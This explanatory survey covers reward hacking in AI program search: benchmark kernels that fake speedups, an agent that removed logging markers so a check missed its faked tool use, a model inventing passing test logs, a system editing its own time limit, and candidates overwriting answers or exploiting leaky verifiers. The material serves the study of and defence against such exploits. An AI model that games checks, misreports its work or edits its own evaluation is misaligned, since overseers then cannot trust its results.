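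Near-constant outputs and similar faults have to be fixed in the task itself. For version 0.1 of KernelBench, Scaling Intelligence Lab reviewed the tasks that METR had criticised for these faults. On level 1, it corrected loss functions that shrank their outputs almost to zero and replaced two tasks. On level 2, it reordered operations that cancelled each other out, such as upsampling followed by pooling that undid it.

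Lin and colleagues looked for bad tasks by running their own optimiser on every draft task. They dropped any task where an agent got a high speedup by exploiting an ambiguity in it. That left 245 tasks. They released 235 and kept 10 for a competition. Their harness also rejects an output of all zeros unless the reference output is all zeros too.

Varying the inputs helps when a shortcut works only for certain values. Scaling Intelligence Lab added an option to draw test inputs from several probability distributions, including skewed and strictly positive ones, but the normal distribution remains the default. Lange and colleagues also vary the initial weights in robust-kbench, the benchmark they built after the AI CUDA Engineer. Varying the weights would have exposed Sakana's kernel with the 112-fold speedup if it did skip the convolution, because that shortcut fails when the scales in the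 group normalisation differ.

### What SOL-ExecBench rejected

Lin and colleagues are unusual in reporting how often each exploit occurred. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, which implies a total of about 4,060.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than asked | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter limits on numerical error |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Comparing function addresses |
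| Work on an untimed stream | 100 | 2.5% | Ban on extra streams |
| Cached output | 67 | 1.6% | Copied inputs, shifted addresses, model judge |
| Other | about 29 | 0.7% | Thread count, repeated random tests, model judge |

The last row covers background threads, candidates that stop computing after the correctness check, and misuse of a PyTorch function for parallel execution. Its count is the number of rejected submissions left after subtracting the other rows, assuming each submission has only one label.

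The harness checks code both by running it and by reading it. While a candidate runs, fixed rules check clear-cut facts, such as the number of threads, the type of the output, and whether the timing functions are still the originals. These tests need little compute and give the same result each time, but they can't distinguish a dictionary of harmless settings from one that holds the answer to the task. A model judge therefore reads every submission before it runs, looking for disguised caching, streams created at runtime and unauthorised access to files.

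The judge can't assess code it can't read, and some submissions contained machine code that the agent had compiled in advance and stored as a long string of text, which the program loaded when it ran. *CANN Bench* may send such files to a person for review. Lin and colleagues require human review only before a kernel becomes a new baseline, because new exploits still appear from time to time.

The 14.5% is the share that the checks flagged, and the share of actual exploits may differ. Lin and colleagues give no error rates for their checks and don't separate the model judge's rejections from those made by the fixed rules. Flags can be wrong. *reward hacking false positives*, a programmer's account of a different leaderboard, describes how adding num_stages=2 to a kernel launch got a submission blocked. This is an ordinary setting that helps a kernel fetch data ahead of time. The code had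 passed every correctness test, and the site's own model reviewer had classified it as legitimate.

### Comparing a time with the hardware's limit

The checks above each look for a particular kind of trick. A different check needs no idea of how the trick works, because it asks only whether the GPU could have done the work in the reported time. A GPU can do only so many arithmetic operations per second and move only so many bytes per second to and from its main memory. The two can overlap, so the shortest possible time is the longer of the two:

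minimum time = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

An operation that has to move 2 GB on an Nvidia H100, which has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, takes at least about 0.6 milliseconds. A reported time of 0.05 milliseconds would need a bandwidth of 40 TB/s, about 12 times what the GPU has. Something is wrong with that measurement, whether the cause is a hidden stream, a stored answer or an exploit nobody has seen before.

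For some operations, the speed of arithmetic sets the minimum running time. Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 MB, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The multiplication also requires about 137 billion operations, which take at least 0.138 milliseconds at the H100's peak of about 990 trillion per second, so any shorter time is suspect. A well-made kernel normally takes longer than this minimum, and the lab recommends a closer look even at a result that only just reaches it.

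The limit has to reflect the least work the task needs, which may be less than the reference does. If one of the two matrices is diagonal, as in Sakana's 51-fold kernel, the multiplication only has to read one full matrix and write another. Moving that 67 MB takes 0.02 milliseconds, so a legitimate kernel could run several times faster than the 0.138-millisecond "limit". Lin and colleagues calculate their limits automatically from the shapes of the tensors and acknowledge that this misses savings that depend on the values. Even for full matrices, the figure of 137 billion assumes the standard method, and other methods, including some that AlphaEvolve found, use fewer multiplications. Kernels can also legitimately beat the memory limit on small inputs if the data stays in the GPU's fast cache between runs. Clearing the cache before each timed run, as Lin and colleagues do, prevents this.

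A time below the limit is therefore a reason to inspect a kernel, but it doesn't prove an exploit. A time above the limit is even weaker evidence that the kernel is legitimate. If a legitimate kernel for the 2 GB operation takes 1 millisecond, a falsely reported time of 0.7 milliseconds would pass because it is still physically possible.

Lin and colleagues also build the limit into their score. If T is the candidate's time, B the baseline's and L the limit, the score is

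S = (B − L) ÷ ((T − L) + (B − L))

With a limit of 50 and a baseline of 100, a candidate with a runtime of 100 scores 0.5, one with a runtime of 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. This scoring reduces the effect of a single false result. Over 235 tasks, one false 124-fold speedup, like that of Sakana's softmax kernel, would add about 0.5 to the average speedup, while a false score of 1 adds at most 0.004 to the average score. But the formula has no cap, so an impossible runtime of 10 would score 5 in the same example. The scheme works only because the harness flags any runtime below the limit for an audit.

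### The rebuilt harnesses

Lange and colleagues designed robust-kbench around kernels from evolutionary search. KernelBench tests each kernel on one input configuration, while robust-kbench uses several, with several sets of initial weights. Its harness estimates running times in more than one way and uses profiling tools to record in detail what the GPU does while the kernel runs. Several tasks also cover the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change during training. The search sped up backward passes less than forward ones, so a benchmark with only forward passes may overstate how much the search speeds up kernels.

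Robust-kbench also uses language models as verifiers. Compiling and testing a kernel takes at least a minute, so three verifiers first read each candidate and look for compilation errors, faulty memory access and wrong numbers. Their accuracies were 0.82, 0.80 and 0.73. Lange and colleagues tuned each verifier's prompt on 30 kernels, a balanced mix of correct and faulty ones, and report that the tuned prompts did about as well on some 20 unseen kernels. The accuracies are rough because the samples were so small.

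In each generation, the search writes eight kernels and runs the four that the verifiers rate highest. With this filter, the proportion of forward-pass kernels that worked rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. The verifiers save GPU time but don't provide much security. A verifier that wrongly accepts a quarter of faulty kernels does little harm if a real test follows, but it would be a weak defence against a search that produces thousands of candidates and keeps whichever ones get through. The verifiers' accuracy figures also refer to ordinary bugs, and a kernel that hides its work on another stream doesn't contain any.

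KernelBench v0.1 made less sweeping changes, but one of them, resizing tasks, affects every measurement. In the original benchmark, dozens of tasks took only microseconds on an H100, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could exceed the computation time. Scaling Intelligence Lab resized the tasks on levels 1 and 2 to take roughly 1 to 15 milliseconds. One simple task, setting negative numbers to zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The lab doesn't regard the benchmark as secure. It reports that new exploits, often harder to detect, appear after it patches the known ones, and it recommends reading the code of any kernel with a high score.

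More recent evaluations combine many of these measures. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* reserves a GPU for each agent team. Its test for one task, speeding up a whole vision network, checks each submission on seven input variants and two sets of random weights. The test also times the PyTorch baseline in the same run as the candidate, so a change in the GPU's speed between runs can't be mistaken for a speedup.

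*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) runs its tests in separate programs, out of the kernel's reach. Its 31 tasks come from changes that developers made to PyTorch and to two systems for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. A coding agent writes the kernel, and the harness installs it in the full system. One program then sends requests to a language model running on that system and measures how long the answers take. Another tests whether the quality of the answers has dropped.

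The kernel can't alter this clock, because the clock runs in a different process. Hiding work on another stream or thread doesn't help either, since the measured time runs until the answer arrives. A stale result would feed into thousands of later calculations and probably spoil the answer. This reasoning is sound for the main exploits in this section, but Huang and colleagues base it on the benchmark's design and did not test it by attacking the benchmark.

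This approach is less sensitive to real gains. If a kernel accounts for 10% of the response time, doubling its speed makes the whole system only about 5% faster. The benchmark also needs a working installation and a full model for each task, which takes a lot of compute when a search evaluates thousands of candidates. It would be more practical as a final check on the best few candidates.

### When is lower precision legitimate?

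In the most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench, which is also the most disputed, a program converts 32-bit inputs to 16 bits, multiplies them, and converts the result back. This is much faster because an H100 GPU does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at about 67 trillion operations per second, compared with 990 trillion for 16-bit matrix multiplication. It is also less precise, since a 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits and a 16-bit number two or three. Rounding a number near 1 to BF16, the most common 16-bit format in AI work, changes it by at most about 0.004, which is within the error of 0.01 that the original KernelBench allowed.

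There is a good case for allowing lower precision, since many AI models already run on 16-bit numbers and users who can tolerate the error get faster programs. Lin and colleagues accept that some 32-bit tasks don't need full precision, and they permit less if the inputs and outputs keep their required types and the result stays within tight limits. They set the limits for most tasks by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs, measuring how much error to expect, and adding a 25% margin. If all 259 submissions rejected for low precision were acceptable, the overall rejection rate would fall from 14.5% to about 8%.

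The main objection is that the comparison is unfair. A 16-bit kernel may beat a 32-bit reference only because it uses a smaller format, a change that a PyTorch user could make with a single setting. Nvidia GPUs also have an intermediate format called TF32, which rounds the inputs of a matrix multiplication to about three digits. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrects for part of this advantage by measuring speedups against a PyTorch baseline that uses TF32.

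Deciding how much error to allow is also hard. Huang and colleagues describe a generated kernel that split a long sum into parts and added them in whatever order they finished. This is a common way to use more of the GPU, but rounding makes the result depend slightly on the order. The kernel also rounded its partial sums differently from the original. It passed every unit test, but in the full model the small errors accumulated over dozens of layers and thousands of steps, and the model did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

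Across the five models that Huang and colleagues tested, an average of 43% of the generated kernels passed all their unit tests, and fewer than half of those preserved the language model's accuracy. The number of tasks is small, so the percentages are rough. A fixed error limit for a single kernel can't show whether its error is acceptable, because the same error may be harmless in a short calculation and damaging in a long one. Benchmark designers can at least specify which precision they allow and let the baseline use it too. If the kernel is meant for a particular model, running that model with the kernel is a more reliable test.

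## How did self-modifying coding agents cheat their own checks?

In May 2025, three months after the AI CUDA Engineer, researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI presented a program search system whose candidates are coding agents that rewrite their own code. In a side experiment, one of these agents got a perfect score on a test for faked tool use by removing the markers the test looked for. Unlike a GPU kernel, which has to get past an evaluator that someone else wrote, the agent could edit code that produced part of the evaluator's evidence.

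### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test of each changed version on a coding benchmark.

Each candidate agent consists of a frozen language model and the Python code around it, which includes the prompts, the tools and the steps the agent follows on a task. Only the code evolves. The first agent had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration has five steps.

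1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
2. A language model reads the parent's logs from a benchmark task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to carry out the proposal, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent works on 10 benchmark tasks, and on more if it does well.
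5. If the new agent still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The agents can't edit the search loop itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe a successor that picks parents by a similar rule, and they give its formula. An agent's weight is

w = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

where a is its score from 0 to 1, m is the average score of the top three agents, and n is its number of working children. If m is 0.45, a childless agent that scores 0.50 has about eight times the weight of a childless agent that scores 0.20. Once the better agent has seven children, the two weights are about equal. Like the similar penalty in ShinkaEvolve, this should slow the spread of an exploit without preventing it.

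Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. The tasks in SWE-bench are reported problems in real Python projects, and those in Polyglot are smaller exercises in several programming languages. The best evolved agents solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent, and 30.7% of the Polyglot tasks, up from 14.2%. Most of the changes were ones a human engineer might make. Later agents could view part of a file and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

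### Logs of tests that never ran

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside most of these agents, sometimes made up tool use when its context was very long. To use a tool, the model has to send a structured request, which the agent's code then carries out. Instead, the model wrote both the request and the result as ordinary text. In an example Zhang and colleagues give from a task on the web framework Django, the model wrote that six database tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, though no test had run. It added that this speed was normal because the tests only imitate the database program.

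The invented test log stays in the model's context, and according to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the agent then carried on as if its changes had passed. Sakana AI describes the fake logs as reward hacking, while the paper calls them hallucination. The paper's term fits better because SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code, so a fake log doesn't raise the agent's score. It may even lower the score if the agent stops looking for a bug that is still there.

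The researchers then asked the system to fix the problem, which meant they had to measure it with a score. Whenever the agent's code ran a real tool call, it wrote special markers into the log beside the tool's name, input and result. When the model faked a call, it imitated these records, including the markers, so a marker in the model's own text indicated a fake call.

Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to 2 points on each. It earned the first point if its log contained no fakes. Only then could it earn the second, by using tools in every call to Claude. The second point was presumably meant to stop agents from scoring well by giving up tools. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

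Three tasks are too few to reliably catch an agent that fakes tool use only some of the time. An agent that faked it on a random 30% of tasks would get through all three about a third of the time, and the search produced many agents. Zhang and colleagues argue that three tasks are enough because an agent that fakes tool use on one will probably do so on others. That is reasonable for an agent that fakes constantly. A high score was a reason to look at an agent's code, but it couldn't show on its own that the problem was gone.

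The researchers told the system not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that objective hacking, their term for reward hacking by a system like this one, happened more often when the functions were visible. They give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Two agents with high scores

The run lasted 150 iterations, and two of its agents stand out. Agent 96 scored 1.67 and agent 114 scored 2.0, the maximum.

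If each point was all or nothing, agent 96's score of 1.67 must come from 2 points on two of the tasks and 1 on the third. In that case, the check found no fakes in its logs, and the agent lost a point only because it did not use tools in every call on one task. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls to make fakes easier to detect. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool use from the model's text whenever the agent's code found that no tool had run.

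It's debatable whether that remedy fixes the problem. The model still invents results, and deleting the text also deletes what the check detects. But the deletion removes the false report too, so the agent is less likely to rely on a test that never ran, and that reliance was the main harm. Zhang and colleagues describe agent 96 as a partial solution, free of objective hacking.

Agent 114 was only two modifications away from the original agent. The second of these changed how the agent recorded a real tool call. In simplified form, the change was:

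```
# Before
log.extend([
    {TOOL_USED_MARKER: name},
    {TOOL_INPUT_MARKER: request},
    {TOOL_RESULT_MARKER: result},
])

# After
log.append({
    "tool_invocation": {
        "name": name, "input": request, "result": result
    }
})
```

The new record holds the same information as the old one, without the markers. The modification also removed the marker from the model's reply to a tool result. The check looked for misplaced markers, so with no markers left it reported no fakes, even though the agent still had the original problem. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the evaluator also awarded the second point, for using tools in every call.

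Every agent could read and edit the markers in its own code, so hiding the checking functions couldn't have prevented this. The check also treated a missing marker as a sign that nothing was wrong. If it had required a marker for each real tool call, agent 114 would have failed. A safer design would record tool calls with a separate program that the agent can't change.

Agent 114 scored highest in the run, and the researchers caught its exploit by reading code. The archive links every agent to its parent and keeps the change between them, so they could trace agent 114 back to the start in two steps. Sakana AI says this record made the problem easy to detect, but that more work is needed to stop the model from attempting such exploits at all.

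### Was the change deliberate?

Sakana AI describes the change as "sabotaging" the detection function, which suggests that the model knew what it was doing. The change broke an explicit instruction, which supports that reading. Objective hacking was also more common when the model could read the checking functions, as one would expect if it used what it read to raise the score.

The code itself looks more innocent. A comment beside the change reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", and the new version keeps all the information in the old one. Language models often tidy code this way without being asked. Because the checking functions were hidden, the model may not have known what the markers were for.

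The search could have produced this result whether or not the agent meant to cheat. If one agent in the run had lost its markers through careless tidying, its score would have jumped to the maximum, and it would have been the first agent that anyone looked at. Selection can produce such exploits without a language model or any intent to cheat, as the 1997 aircraft-braking software showed. Dharna and colleagues recount another case, in which a circuit that Bird and Layzell evolved to generate a steady signal instead became a radio receiver and scored well by amplifying signals from nearby computers.

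Rerunning the search with the same markers and instruction, but with a score that doesn't depend on the markers, could help to settle the question. If new agents drop the markers just as often, carelessness is the better explanation, but if they drop them less often, the changes were probably aimed at the score. The comparison should count new agents before selection favours any of them. What the model wrote just before the change would also be useful evidence, and the *Darwin Gödel Machine* code repository links to the model's output logs from the paper's experiments.

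The score is wrong whether the model removed the markers through careless tidying or to raise its score, but the repair depends on which it was. A check that fails when markers are missing would deal with careless tidying. It would be less reliable against a model trying to raise its score, which could write fake markers in the right places.

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Sakana AI system that writes and runs machine-learning experiments and then writes papers about them. When some of its experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The edit came from the model's ordinary attempts to get a failing experiment to finish, not from evolutionary selection, since the system didn't select programs by score.

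### Do the headline gains hold up?

The marker exploit doesn't by itself cast doubt on the 50.0% and 30.7%. Those scores didn't depend on markers or on anything else in an agent's log. The agent handed in its changed code, and tests that it hadn't seen while working decided whether the task was solved. An agent could still have overfitted to the benchmark or found a different flaw in it, so the more relevant evidence is how the evolved agents did in settings that the search hadn't used. Zhang and colleagues report these transfer results:

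| Evolved on | Tested on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The third row is the most convincing because the agent had evolved without any Polyglot tasks, yet it did almost as well on them as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot (30.7%). A trick that depended on SWE-bench's files or tests would have been useless on Polyglot. Changing the model, as in the first two rows, is a weaker test of overfitting because the benchmark stays the same.

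The 4.5-point gain in the last row could be chance if it rests on 200 tasks, like the first two rows, because each score would then have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. An agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as the agent evolved on all of them, and much better than the original agent.

Transfer between the benchmarks can't rule out a weakness they share. Both use unit tests to decide whether a task is solved, so code that passes the tests without fixing the problem would count as a success on either one.

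The scores on the search's own tasks may also be somewhat too high, partly because of noise. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. With 50 tasks the standard error is about 6.5 points, so picking the best of many agents could easily produce a gap of this size. The paper's abstract gives the lower figure.

The second is a possible leak. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, reprints the prompt that the original system used to propose improvements. For a given SWE-bench task, the prompt includes the benchmark's private tests and their results. The agents didn't see these while solving tasks, and the prompt asks for improvements that aren't specific to any one project. Even so, the private tests somewhat influenced the code of later agents, so SWE-bench wasn't strictly a held-out test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic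 Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), recommends measuring gains on tasks that don't overlap with the ones that drove the improvement. The move from SWE-bench to Polyglot meets that standard.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), a second research group, have since run the system with other models as a baseline for their own method in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. The system's score rose from 40.0% to 53.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, a gain of eight tasks, and from 20.3% to 27.1% on Polyglot. These gains are smaller than the original ones, but the starting scores were higher and the budget was limited to 800 task evaluations. The basic result, that the system finds better agents, seems sound.

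### What the successors report

The Huxley-Gödel Machine differs mainly in how it chooses parents. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be. The weighted correlation was only 0.285 on the 60 SWE-bench tasks. Their system instead judges an agent by its whole family, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

family score = tests passed by the family ÷ tests taken by the family

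With this rule, the search reached 56.7% on the same 60 tasks, two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a longer run on all 500 human-checked tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the same agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the original agent. Both are relative gains of about 15%, so there is little sign that the agent had merely adapted to SWE-bench Verified.

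Wang and colleagues report no exploits. The safeguard they name is a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an agent from affecting other systems but doesn't prevent it from cheating on its score. The Darwin Gödel Machine also ran in a sandbox, and agent 114 cheated without leaving it.

The family score could make an exploit more damaging. Every test that an exploiting agent passes also counts for its ancestors, which makes the search more likely to return to that branch. Exploits may also be harder to find in the record. Wang and colleagues read the changes by hand and found that many agents had saved a description of their own edits as a file in their code. The next edit then contained a description of a description, and so on, which the researchers call "mind-bending" to read. Checking files like these would be much harder than checking Agent 114's history, which was two short steps.

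*Hyperagents* also lets agents rewrite the step that proposes improvements, which is fixed in the original system. Zhang and colleagues applied the method outside coding as well, to predicting whether conferences accepted research papers, writing reward functions that train a simulated robot, and grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

They describe their safeguards more specifically than Wang and colleagues do. Agents cannot edit the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of iterations, a restriction meant partly to keep them from gaming the evaluation. They also never see the final test tasks. For paper review and mathematics grading, agents can study their results on 100 training tasks, but the system chooses parents by their scores on 100 separate validation tasks, so storing the training answers would not help an agent at that stage.

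An agent can cheat an evaluator it can't reach if the evaluator relies on evidence that the agent produces about itself. This happened in the marker experiment, where the checking functions were also out of reach. The hyperagents' tasks are safer in this respect because the evaluator scores the final product, such as a decision to accept a paper or the behaviour of a trained robot, not the agent's account of how it worked.

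Zhang and colleagues name evaluation gaming as a risk and concede that hiding the test tasks doesn't stop agents from gaming the training tasks. Their safety discussion gives no example of gaming, but this is weak evidence that there were no exploits, because their account of their safeguards doesn't include a systematic search for them. The same is true of Wang and colleagues.

At one point, a hyperagent came close to an exploit by accepting 99% of the papers it reviewed. Its accuracy was 49%, about the same as guessing. Monitoring code the hyperagent had written detected the bias, and after a correction the agent's accuracy rose to 63%. This was an ordinary failure and not an exploit because the score was poor, but it was poor only because about half of the papers in the sample were rejected ones. If the sample had contained mostly accepted papers, accepting everything would have scored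 well, and no one could have told from the score that the agent had stopped judging the papers.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. Average test performance on paper review and robot rewards was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' handwritten rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that future versions could also edit their own evaluation process, which the agents currently cannot change.

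## What loopholes did program search find in mathematics?

FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that found the 512-point cap set, also found where in memory its evaluator kept the correct answer and changed that answer to one easier to match. Alexander Novikov, one of its developers, described the exploit to Dharna and colleagues, who published the account in August 2026. A computer can often check a proposed mathematical object completely, which should make mathematics one of the safer fields for program search. But complete checks can be slow, so many evaluators test an approximation of the problem, and candidates have scored well by exploiting the difference between the two.

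### Tampering with the test

FunSearch's candidate overwrote the "golden answer" that the evaluator used for comparison, whereas the AI CUDA Engineer's unfinished kernel relied on a leftover copy of the right answer. For example, if the correct answer is the list (3, 1, 4), a candidate can change it to (0, 0, 0), return three zeros, and pass. If the evaluator reuses the overwritten list, it will also reject later candidates that return (3, 1, 4).

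Novikov doesn't name the task, but it was presumably not the search for larger cap sets, which has no known answer to store. In any case, anyone can check the 512-point set without FunSearch. Any two points in the grid form a line with exactly one other point, so a program can verify the set by checking that, for each of its 130,816 pairs, this other point is not in the set.

Novikov lists several other types of exploit without giving details, but simple examples show how they can work.

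- **Changed inputs.** Python passes a list to a function without copying it. If the task is to pack items into bins, a function can shrink the items in the list and use fewer bins. An evaluator that checks the packing against the same list will find no error. Candidates also changed global variables, which can have the same effect.
- **Wrong types.** Some candidates returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected real ones. Suppose the task is to find two numbers that add up to 2 and have the smallest possible sum of squares. The best real answer is 1 and 1, for a sum of 2. The complex numbers 1 + 10i and 1 − 10i also add up to 2, but their squares add up to −198.
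- **Degenerate outputs.** Some candidates returned vectors that were all the same. Suppose the score is the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between points. If all the points coincide, the ratio is 0 ÷ 0, which numerical software usually records as NaN, "not a number". Every "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that rejects ratios greater than 10 lets it through.

Candidates also called library functions whose names the language model had guessed. Novikov thinks evolving code and then running it is particularly prone to reward hacking, probably more so than evolving a more restricted kind of object. FunSearch's programs were short, so limiting candidate length isn't enough protection. These exploits are fairly simple to fix. The evaluator can give the candidate a copy of its inputs, keep the answer in a separate process, and reject outputs with the wrong type,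 repeated points or NaN values.

### Gaps between the test points

AlphaEvolve's candidates also exploited evaluators that ran exactly as written. Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" while working on 67 problems. They attribute it to numerical verifiers that test a condition at only some of the points where it has to hold and, in some set-ups, to unreliable answers from cheap language models. AlphaEvolve still slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

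Their example of a leaky condition is positivity, the requirement that a function never falls below zero. A computer can't evaluate a function at infinitely many points, so a simple verifier uses a grid. Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the smallest possible average. The best honest answer is 0. If the verifier checks only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, it will accept

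f(x) = 1 − 100 sin²(10πx)

The sine is 0 at every grid point, so the function equals 1 there. Halfway between grid points it equals −99, and its average is −49. Replacing 100 with a larger number lowers the average without limit.

A finer grid doesn't solve the problem, because a candidate can use a wave with a higher frequency. Random test points would expose this function almost at once, since it is negative on about 94% of the interval, but they could miss a narrow dip in another function. A safer check uses a bound on the function's slope. If the slope never exceeds L and the grid points are a distance h apart, the function can fall at most Lh/2 below its value at the nearest grid point, so the verifier can require a value of at least Lh/2 at each grid point. The wave has a maximum slope of about 3,142, so with h = 0.1 it fails because it would need values of at least 157. A function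 with a maximum slope of 2 would need values of only 0.1.

Verifiers that accept approximate equality can also be exploited. Terence Tao, who ran the experiments with Georgiev, writes in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their verification code. Some of its proposals were degenerate, and others exploited lenient scoring of approximate solutions. One task was to find a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices equidistant from it, but the first verifier accepted distances that were only nearly equal.

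Such a verifier is easy to satisfy without solving the problem. If four vertices lie within a billionth of one point, and four more lie within a billionth of another point one unit away, then every vertex has four others at a distance of 1, give or take two billionths. The polygon is practically a line segment, and the nearly equal distances have no geometric significance. Requiring a minimum distance between vertices would block this trick, but only exact equality would settle the original question.

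### Fast arithmetic or exact arithmetic

Rounding can hide a dip below zero even if the verifier checks the right place. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this in a problem about a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. A form of uncertainty principle says that if both are negative at zero, they can't both stay nonnegative beyond a point very close to zero. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which the function f is never negative, and A(f̂) the same distance for its transform f̂. The product A(f) × A(f̂) is always at least some constant C, whose exact value is unknown.

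Any suitable function gives an upper bound on C. AlphaEvolve searched for functions equal to their own transform, and the verifier estimated where each one last changed sign. If the verifier missed a later dip below zero, it would report a bound that was too low.

Most of the functions had double roots, where a curve touches zero without crossing it, and these are easy to get wrong. The polynomial x² − 2x + 1 touches zero at x = 1. Subtracting 10⁻¹⁸ makes it negative between 1 − 10⁻⁹ and 1 + 10⁻⁹. Ordinary floating-point numbers keep only about 16 significant digits, so the computer stores the constant term 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ as 1, which removes the negative interval.

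Georgiev and colleagues therefore tried two verifiers, a fast but "leaky" one that used floating-point arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that used rational arithmetic. Rational arithmetic stores every number as a fraction of two whole numbers and never rounds, so evaluating a polynomial of degree 20 at a fraction with a 10-digit denominator can produce a denominator of about 200 digits. With a slower verifier, each candidate could try fewer functions in its fixed time budget. The paper doesn't report how much slower the exact verifier was or how often the fast one was wrong. Georgiev and colleagues had to use extended precision and rational arithmetic to get a usable verifier for a related bound on sphere packing.

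A known lower bound can expose a false upper bound. Mathematicians had already proved that C is at least 0.2025, so a claimed upper bound of 0.15 would be wrong. AlphaEvolve's best upper bound was about 0.3216. Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves have a better one, 0.3102, in unpublished work. If their result is right, C is also below 0.3216, so AlphaEvolve's bound is true even if its verifier had a loophole, but it isn't a record.

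### Searching fast and checking exactly

A search can use fast arithmetic and check only the final result exactly. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) did this for matrix multiplication in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations, and nobody knows the smallest possible exponent ω. The textbook method gives 3. In August 2026 they lowered the best proven upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

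An earlier theorem by Alman and colleagues turns the problem into an optimisation problem, in which any parameters that satisfy certain constraints prove a bound on ω. Dupont and colleagues wrote a program to optimise nearly 7 million parameters in floating-point arithmetic, and AlphaEvolve then improved the program. The bound improved by only 0.000162, and AlphaEvolve contributed about 40% of that gain. With a gain this small, even a slightly violated constraint could have produced a false record.

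After the search, they rounded the parameters to fractions and recomputed everything in rational arithmetic. The constraints also contain logarithms, most of which are irrational, so they replaced each logarithm with a fraction slightly above or below it, whichever made the constraints harder to satisfy. For example, the main constraint requires a total of at least 8 log₂ 7, or 22.45883…, and any total of at least 22.4589 satisfies it. Rounding this way can make the proven bound slightly worse than necessary, but it can't make it falsely better.

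Dupont and colleagues treated the largest possible entropy of certain probability distributions in the same way. It has no exact formula, so they computed an approximation and added the largest error it could have. They say they are preparing to release the solution and the verification code.

### When the verifier evolves too

Some checks are too slow to run during a search, even in ordinary arithmetic. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve to study MAX-4-CUT, the problem of colouring a graph's vertices with four colours so that as many edges as possible join different colours. They proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than about 98.7% of the maximum number of such edges, so no efficient algorithm can do it under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. The previous figure was 98.83%.

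The proof by Nagda and colleagues relies on a gadget, a small graph that translates a constraint from a problem already known to be hard. AlphaEvolve searched for good gadgets, and a verifier scored each one by finding its best colouring. A gadget with 19 vertices has 4¹⁹ colourings, or about 275 billion, so Nagda and colleagues had AlphaEvolve evolve the verifier as well. Each version's score was the size of the problems it could solve in an average of one second. The final version took about a second per gadget of 19 vertices, 10,000 times faster than brute force, which would have taken nearly three hours.

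The obvious way for an evolved verifier to cheat is to skip colourings it needs to check. Nagda and colleagues illustrate gadgets with a simpler example that replaces a single constraint with ten smaller ones. Some assignment satisfies seven of the ten if the original constraint holds, but none satisfies more than six if it doesn't. A wider gap between these two maximums gives a stronger hardness result. A faulty verifier that missed the best assignment in the second case might return five instead of six, making the gadget look better than it is.

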